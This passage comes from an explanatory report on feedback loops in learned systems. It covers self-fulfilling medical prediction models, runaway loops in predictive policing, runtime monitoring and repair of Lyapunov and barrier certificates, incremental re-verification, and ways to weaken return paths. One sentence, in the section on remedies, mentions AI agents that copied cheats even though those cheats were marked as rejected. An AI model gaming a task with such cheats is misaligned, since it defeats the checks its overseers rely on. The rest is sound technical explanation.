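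Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. A model's own words are its actions, while the user's words are observations. If the model treats both alike, it can take its own guess about the user's intention as evidence for that intention. If the model's text then enters a training set, retraining reinforces the mistake. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the user's messages make the hidden information clear.

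Their remedy, as in the imitation learning described earlier, is to have the expert correct the model's own choices during training. Recordings do not show what would have happened if the model had chosen differently from the expert, and Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes another way accurate prediction can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a model learns chess from many weak players and a few strong ones. Weak players usually lose after sacrificing a queen, so the model correctly predicts that a loss will usually follow a sacrifice. If its users then ask for moves that usually lead to a win, it avoids sacrifices, even where a strong player would make one and win.

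### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors sometimes use predictions of survival to decide who receives a treatment. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

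Suppose the two tumour types are equally common, and the hospital treats patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50 per cent.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates patients. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises here because using the model has widened the difference between the two groups. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would conclude that the model is working well.

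Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. It would detect a change here, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model predicts 20 per cent, which is still below the threshold, so the same patients go without treatment. Because the new predictions are correct, the model is now performatively stable and well calibrated, although it is still harmful.

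Poor calibration after deployment can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients, the treatment either does not change or has no effect. A model that improves treatment must therefore lose its calibration.

The AUC can also fall because a model helps. Suppose a model separates untreated patients into two equally large groups, one with a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10 per cent risk. If the model's prediction leads doctors to give the first group a preventive drug that halves its risk, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdraws models when their AUC falls would then withdraw a model that is helping to prevent heart attacks.

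van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in the AUC means in each case:

| Who receives treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | everyone treated | harm | benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | nobody treated | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | everyone treated | benefit | harm |
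| Patients at high risk | nobody treated | harm | benefit |

The table applies when the model divides patients into two groups, the proportions of the groups stay the same, and doctors follow the model. The results come from proofs and simulations, not from hospital records. The simulations produced harmful models with a rising AUC even when the treatment effects were moderate. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives it to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

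Withholding treatment also removes the data that could reveal the mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent, nobody may notice when improved technology would allow more of them to live. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that a self-fulfilling prediction hinders learning even if it does not change the outcome. When a patient dies without receiving a treatment, the records look the same whether or not the treatment would have worked.

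### Patrols that follow earlier patrols

Police departments use software to predict where crime will occur, and send patrols there. The patrols record the crimes they discover, and these records become data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

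If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls converges with probability one, but to a random number. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The loop therefore settles on a share that does not reflect the equal crime rates.

If the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the second area eventually receives all the patrols. Let p be its current share of the balls. Its expected share of new balls is

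11p / (11p + 10(1 − p)),

which is larger than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. At p = 0.524, which is the area's true share of crime, the formula gives 0.548, so the share keeps rising. Once all the patrols go to one area, all the records come from there too. The model then predicts perfectly where officers will record crime, although almost half of the crime is elsewhere.

With such similar crime rates, this would take far too long to matter. The number of balls for the first area grows roughly as the 10/11th power of the number for the second, so the urn must grow about 10¹¹-fold for the ratio of the first to the second to fall tenfold. On any realistic timescale, the early history of patrols matters more than the small difference in crime rates.

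The loop can run away much faster if the rates differ more and old records lose their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland using estimated rates of drug crime, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. The area with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent within 1,000 simulated days. When half of the data came from crimes reported by residents, the error was smaller but did not disappear.

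Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the records. When an officer discovers a crime, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to the other area. Suppose 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and 10 per cent to area B. The software then keeps 10 per cent of the records from A and 90 per cent of those from B. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, the unequal patrols no longer affect the balance of the data. With crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B's share of patrols settles at 52.4 per cent.

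The correction changes only the input data, so a police department could use it without access to the software's code. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, the corrected predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct shares. The method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise. The correction also makes patrols proportional to crime, which is the goal they chose and not necessarily the best way to police a city.

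*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a similar remedy for medicine, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This can work only if some patients in each group still receive the treatment, because otherwise no weighting can show what the treatment would have achieved.

### Is stability still worth having?

Arguably, a stable loop with the wrong target is at least easy to correct, whereas an unstable loop cannot hold any target. In the running example, an engineer who notices that the sensor is faulty can subtract one unit from each reading, and the plant then settles at 0. If the plant's growth factor were 1.8, the loop would diverge even with the sensor corrected.

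Stability also has practical advantages for learned models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, the stable model approximates the optimal one well. Instability can lead to larger errors. In the earlier example where people do the opposite of what the model predicts, every retrained model has a squared error of 1. The optimal prediction, ½, has an error of only ¼, but it is not performatively stable, so the developer can keep it only by no longer retraining. Stopping is possible because a model stays the same when nobody retrains it, whereas an unstable plant needs constant feedback.

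The reply leaves out that a stable loop also returns to a wrong answer after a disturbance. If someone moves the plant with the faulty sensor from −1.4 to 0, it goes to −0.7, then −1.05, and continues back toward −1.4. Correcting the state has no lasting effect, so the engineer has to change the loop itself, as Ensign and colleagues do when they discard records. Similarly, a doctor who overrides the survival model for one patient may help that patient, but the next retraining will hardly change the prediction for the group.

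In Miller and colleagues' example, the loop would reach a better model if it were unstable. If the sensitivity were 1.2 instead of 0.8, each round of retraining would multiply θ by 1.2, moving it away from 0, the worst model, until it reached −10 or 10, where the performative risk is lowest.

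## How can a guarantee be kept valid after deployment?

A stability proof describes the loop as engineers modelled it before deployment. Afterwards, parts wear out, developers update the controller, and outputs feed back into the observations along paths nobody knew about. The proof doesn't account for these changes, but engineers can check many of its assumptions while the loop runs. In the running example, the certificate V = x² for the loop x' = 0.5x assumes that the controller applies −0.7 times its reading, that each reading is half the previous one, and that the state stays in the certified region. Engineers can test all three using only a record of readings and outputs.

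### What a rise in V proves

If the loop has no noise, V must fall at every step inside the certified region, so a single rise proves that the real loop differs from the verified one. Checking that V falls detects the faulty sensor from the first section, because V stops falling when the sensor's readings settle at −0.4 instead of 0. It also detects the log with c = 1, where the state goes from 8 to 4 and then to 5.92, so V rises on the second step. An alarm set to trigger when the deviation exceeds 8 would take about 80 steps.

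A rise in V means that the old proof no longer applies, but the loop may still be stable. With c = 0.5, for example, V can rise even though the loop settles.

A steady decline in V proves even less. If the same loop starts from x = 8 with no previous output, V falls at each of the first four steps, although it is not a Lyapunov function for this loop. A stricter monitor would detect the problem, because V should fall to a quarter of its value at each step but falls by only 2 per cent at the second step. No monitor, however, can check states that the loop hasn't visited. In the loop with limited control, a trajectory from 4 to 0 doesn't show that a start at 5.1 would diverge.

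For continuous-time plants, a monitor has to estimate the rate of change of V from successive readings. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) gives a bound on the error of this estimate that is proportional to the time between readings. The monitor can miss a violation smaller than that error.

### How long a violation can go unseen in a noisy loop

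With noise, V may rise on any given step even if the certificate is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an imaginary bet to collect evidence over many steps. The monitor starts with one unit of money. Before each step it stakes a fraction λ of the money against the certificate, and after the step it multiplies the money by 1 + λW. The score W is positive if V ends up higher than the certificate allows on average, and is never below −1.

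While the certificate holds, the average of W is at most zero, so the money cannot grow in expectation, whatever the stakes. Kushner's bound therefore applies to the money, and a monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot starts 10 units from its target and stops when it is within 1. At each step it either moves 0.01 forwards or, with probability 1/4, slips back 0.01. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor scores a slip as 3/4 and a forward step as −1/4, so the average score is zero while the slip probability stays at 1/4. The table shows roughly how long an alarm takes if the floor becomes more slippery everywhere and the monitor happens to use the best constant stake.

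| Chance of a slip | Average score | Steps to an alarm | Steps to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.01 | 11,300 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 470 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 22 | no progress on average |

At 26 per cent, the robot usually arrives long before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. At 30 per cent, the certificate is false, but the robot still arrives, only a quarter later than planned, so an alarm is evidence against the certificate rather than a prediction that the robot will fail.

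A real monitor doesn't know the best stake and may have lost money before the violation began. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that if the average score is at least ε, an alarm follows with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²)·ln(1/(δργ))

steps. Here δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and ρ is the money behind a suitable stake when the violation starts. With ε, δ and γ all at 0.05 and ρ at 1, this comes to about 19,000 steps. A violation half as large takes four times as long.

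Their experiments show the same difficulty. When they weakened a linear controller's output by 5 per cent, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each of three monitors missed the failure in more than half of 50 runs. With a 20 per cent reduction, all three detected it in every run, after a median of 1,300 to 2,300 observations. Violations confined to part of the state space can be even harder to detect. In a model of a heated building, a monitor that weighted all past observations equally never raised an alarm, because good behaviour elsewhere outweighed the violations. A monitor that gave more weight to observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs.

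In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar bet to monitor barrier certificates, which bound the probability that a system ever leaves a safe set. They tested the monitor on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions. Fewer runs were unsafe when the alarms triggered a preset intervention, and the monitor needed only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

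### Checking just ahead of the state

A monitor that waits for V to rise may leave too little time to respond. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead verify the certificate over the states that the plant could soon reach. If readings arrive every 0.1 seconds and a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds so that a warning always comes in time.

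Checking a guarantee along one trajectory takes far less work than proving it for the full state space, because a trajectory visits only a small part of that space. A grid with 100 points in each direction has a trillion points in six dimensions, while a grid along one trajectory needs only about 100. The check has to cover a somewhat wider region than the trajectory because the future trajectory is uncertain, and it needs a reliable limit on how far the plant can move in the time available. An unknown return path from the controller's outputs to its observations could make that limit wrong.

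### Repairing the controller and the certificate

Monitoring also produces data for retraining. Yu and colleagues run a controller many times, collect the states that a monitor flags, and retrain the controller and certificate on them. They need to be able to run the plant, but they don't need its equations. One of their monitors flags states where the certificate's conditions fail. The other is predictive and calculates how soon the plant could reach an unsafe state if it accelerated towards that state as hard as possible.

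The method was tested in simulation on a delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones and on a ship in a river with 32 other ships. The drone had eight state variables and the ship had six. The drone's controller came with a learned barrier function.

| Drone controller | Time in safe states | Time the barrier's main condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 94.0% | 45.4% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 96.6% | not reported |
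| Retrained on states where the certificate fails | 99.1% | 90.7% |
| Retrained with the predictive monitor, best setting | 99.1% | 91.7% |

Using the certificate helped because it flags states that lead to a collision as well as the collision itself. The ship's controller was already safe almost all the time, so Yu and colleagues repaired only its certificate, which then had far fewer violations. They also trained a Lyapunov function for the drone. After 25,000 monitored runs and 3,000 detected violations, the share of time in which the function decreased as required rose from 83 to 91 per cent.

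A function that fails the Lyapunov conditions 9 per cent of the time is still not a Lyapunov function, and Yu and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee after repair. The repaired drone spent about one second of each two-minute run in an unsafe state. Retraining also changes which states the controller visits, so the monitor has to run again. If the plant's equations are known, the repaired controller still needs a proof.

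### Verifying again after an update

Each update to a controller invalidates its proof, but the verifier may be able to reuse much of the old work, because a small update rarely changes which cuts branch-and-bound verification needs. In the earlier example, the verifier needed five checks to split [0.5, 1] into three pieces that passed. If the gain changes from 0.7 to 0.72, the verifier can start from those three pieces, and all of them pass again. If the gain falls to 0.5, two of the three fail and need further cuts. Either way, the result is a full proof, because the verifier checks every piece against the new controller.

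Reusing the pieces saves at most about half of the checks. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) saves more by also dropping cuts that had helped little and favouring those that had helped most. The method was tested on networks updated by rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits, which makes a network run faster. Verification was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

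Reuse saves less time as updates get larger. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2 per cent, verification with reuse was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting afresh. At 10 per cent, reuse was slower for four of the five networks, since the old cuts no longer suited the new network. Retraining on new data could easily change a controller that much.

These tests covered properties of networks alone, not Lyapunov conditions for a network and plant together. For small controllers, redoing the proof from scratch may also be fast enough. Shi and colleagues verified a planar quadrotor controller with full measurements in 49 seconds.

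### When the plant has changed as well

If engineers know the plant's new equations, they can reuse the old pieces in the same way. With a growth factor of 1.25 instead of 1.2, all three pieces in the example still pass. The problem is harder when engineers don't know how the plant has changed.

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) provides a valid guarantee for noisy systems after a change that affects only a known set of states. Its certificate C is at most 1 at the start and falls on average until the system reaches its target. By the same argument as Kushner's bound, the system has at most a 1/m chance of ever reaching a state where C is m or more. *VeRecycle* therefore treats the changed states as if they were unsafe. If the lowest value of C among them is m, the probability of success is at least the lower of 1 − 1/m and the old guarantee.

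In one example, a robot is guaranteed at least an 88 per cent chance of getting from one room of a warehouse to the next without hitting a wall. After an obstacle appears in a nearby room, the guarantee falls to 70 per cent, which holds whatever the robot does in that room. Calculating the new figure takes about a thousandth of the computing time needed for a new certificate. If C is below 1 anywhere in the changed area, the route keeps no guarantee, but another route may still have one. On a longer journey, a spill reduced the guarantee on the planned route to zero, and the method found a detour with at least a 33 per cent chance of success.

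Similar savings are possible when a system has many parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports that reusing controllers and local certificates cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds for a line of automated and human-driven vehicles. These savings depend on knowing where the change is, but a new return path through a log, or a population that reacts to the controller, may change the plant's behaviour in every state.

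### Estimating feedback from two retrainings

For a model that developers retrain, the most important unknown is often how strongly its predictions influence the data. Hardt shows that two retrainings can be enough to measure this. In his video example without a penalty, retraining replaces a prediction f with s + bf, where s is the stable signal and b is the influence of the prediction. Subtracting each prediction from the next cancels s, so each change in the prediction is b times the previous change.

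Suppose the predictions are 0, 1 and 1.8. The changes are 1 and 0.8, so their ratio b is 0.8. The signal s is then 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, and the fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The platform could deploy that prediction immediately instead of approaching it over many rounds. If training includes a penalty p, b is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + p. The method also works when retraining diverges. Predictions of 0, 1 and 2.5 give b = 1.5, so the platform can detect the divergence after two rounds.

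The calculation assumes that s and b stay the same between the two retrainings. If the environment drifts, the same three predictions can have quite different causes:

| Signal s at the first retraining | At the second | Influence b | Later predictions if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | approach 5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | grow without limit |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0 | stay at 1.8 |

Monitoring the prediction error doesn't separate these cases, because the prediction of 1 has an error of 0.8 in all three rows. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*, use this kind of monitoring, detecting drift by looking for a rise in the average error over recent samples.

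Drift distorts the estimate of b most when the loop has nearly settled, because the estimate divides by a small change in the prediction. With b = 0.8 and s = 1, retraining twice moves a prediction from 4.9 to 4.92 and then to 4.936. If s rises by just 0.02 before the second retraining, the last value is 4.956 and the estimate of b jumps to 1.8. This is the problem of insufficient excitation again, and deliberately changing the deployed model would give a more reliable estimate. Measuring s directly would also help, but it requires some people whom the model doesn't affect.

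### Ways to weaken a return path

If the feedback is too strong, or nobody can measure it, the designer can try to weaken it.

| Remedy | Assumption it restores | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the system's own outputs | the input reflects the plant, not the system's own record | every system that copies the data must preserve the marks | exact for a known log, indirect for learned systems |
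| Hold back a group from the model | some data don't depend on the model | the group loses any benefit from the model | follows from Hardt's equation, but only if the groups don't affect each other |
| Add outside data | part of the training data stays fixed | collecting the data and keeping them current | theorems and experiments on generative models |
| Fall back to a simple controller | the loop is one that has a proof | less freedom for the learned controller | a proof, as long as the plant model is right |

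Marking works best if software can use the marks to remove the returning signal. In the log example, if the marks identify which part of the controller's reading is cz, the controller can subtract it, which restores x' = 0.5x. Removing even half of the signal lowers c from 1 to 0.5, so the loop settles instead of diverging. But a learned system that only reads the marks may ignore them, as some of Vaid's agents did when they copied cheats marked as rejected. Marks are also hard to add later, so the image filter described earlier had to estimate which training images were real.

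A held-back group measures the stable signal, s, directly. In the second row of the table of predictions, exposed visitors watch for 1.8 minutes on average after a prediction of 1, while held-back visitors watch for 0.3. The difference gives b = 1.5 despite the drift. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a held-back group of 100 visitors gives s to within about 0.5 minutes, and a group of 10,000 gives it to within about 0.05.

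Holding back a group from the model weakens the loop only if the developer trains on that group's data. If the group supplies a share h of the training data, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by (1 − h)b instead of b, so with b = 1.5 the loop settles when h is above a third. For a lender or a hospital, holding back a group means making some decisions without the model, which may be costly or unethical. The measurement is also wrong if people exposed to the model influence the held-back group, for example by recommending videos to them.

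Outside data reduce the feedback by the same factor as data from a held-back group, and Bertrand and colleagues' theorem and the experiments on image models support using them in generative loops. But old outside data don't reflect later changes in the world. Suppose b is 1.5 and half of the training data come from outside, with an average of 1. If the stable signal then falls from 1 to 0.3, predictions settle at 2.6. They would settle at 1.2 if that half came from a current held-back group.

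A fallback controller doesn't need any of these measurements. In the Simplex architecture, which Henzinger and colleagues cite, a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions. The backup must take over while it can still recover. Suppose a learned controller runs the loop with limited control, and the backup is the usual gain of 0.7, which recovers from any state between −5 and 5. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes outwards with its full output of 1, taking x to 1.2x + 1. The new state is below 5 only if x is below 3.33, so the backup must take over by then. If switching takes one step longer, the limit falls to 1.94.

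This guarantee assumes nothing about the learned controller except its output limit, but it does depend on the plant. If wear raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.3, the backup recovers only from states within 3.33, and the old switching rule acts too late. Returning control to the learned controller may also require a minimum dwell time between switches. When the plant is a population, such as a recommender's users, there may be no verified fallback, because reinstating last year's recommender doesn't undo how its users have changed since then.
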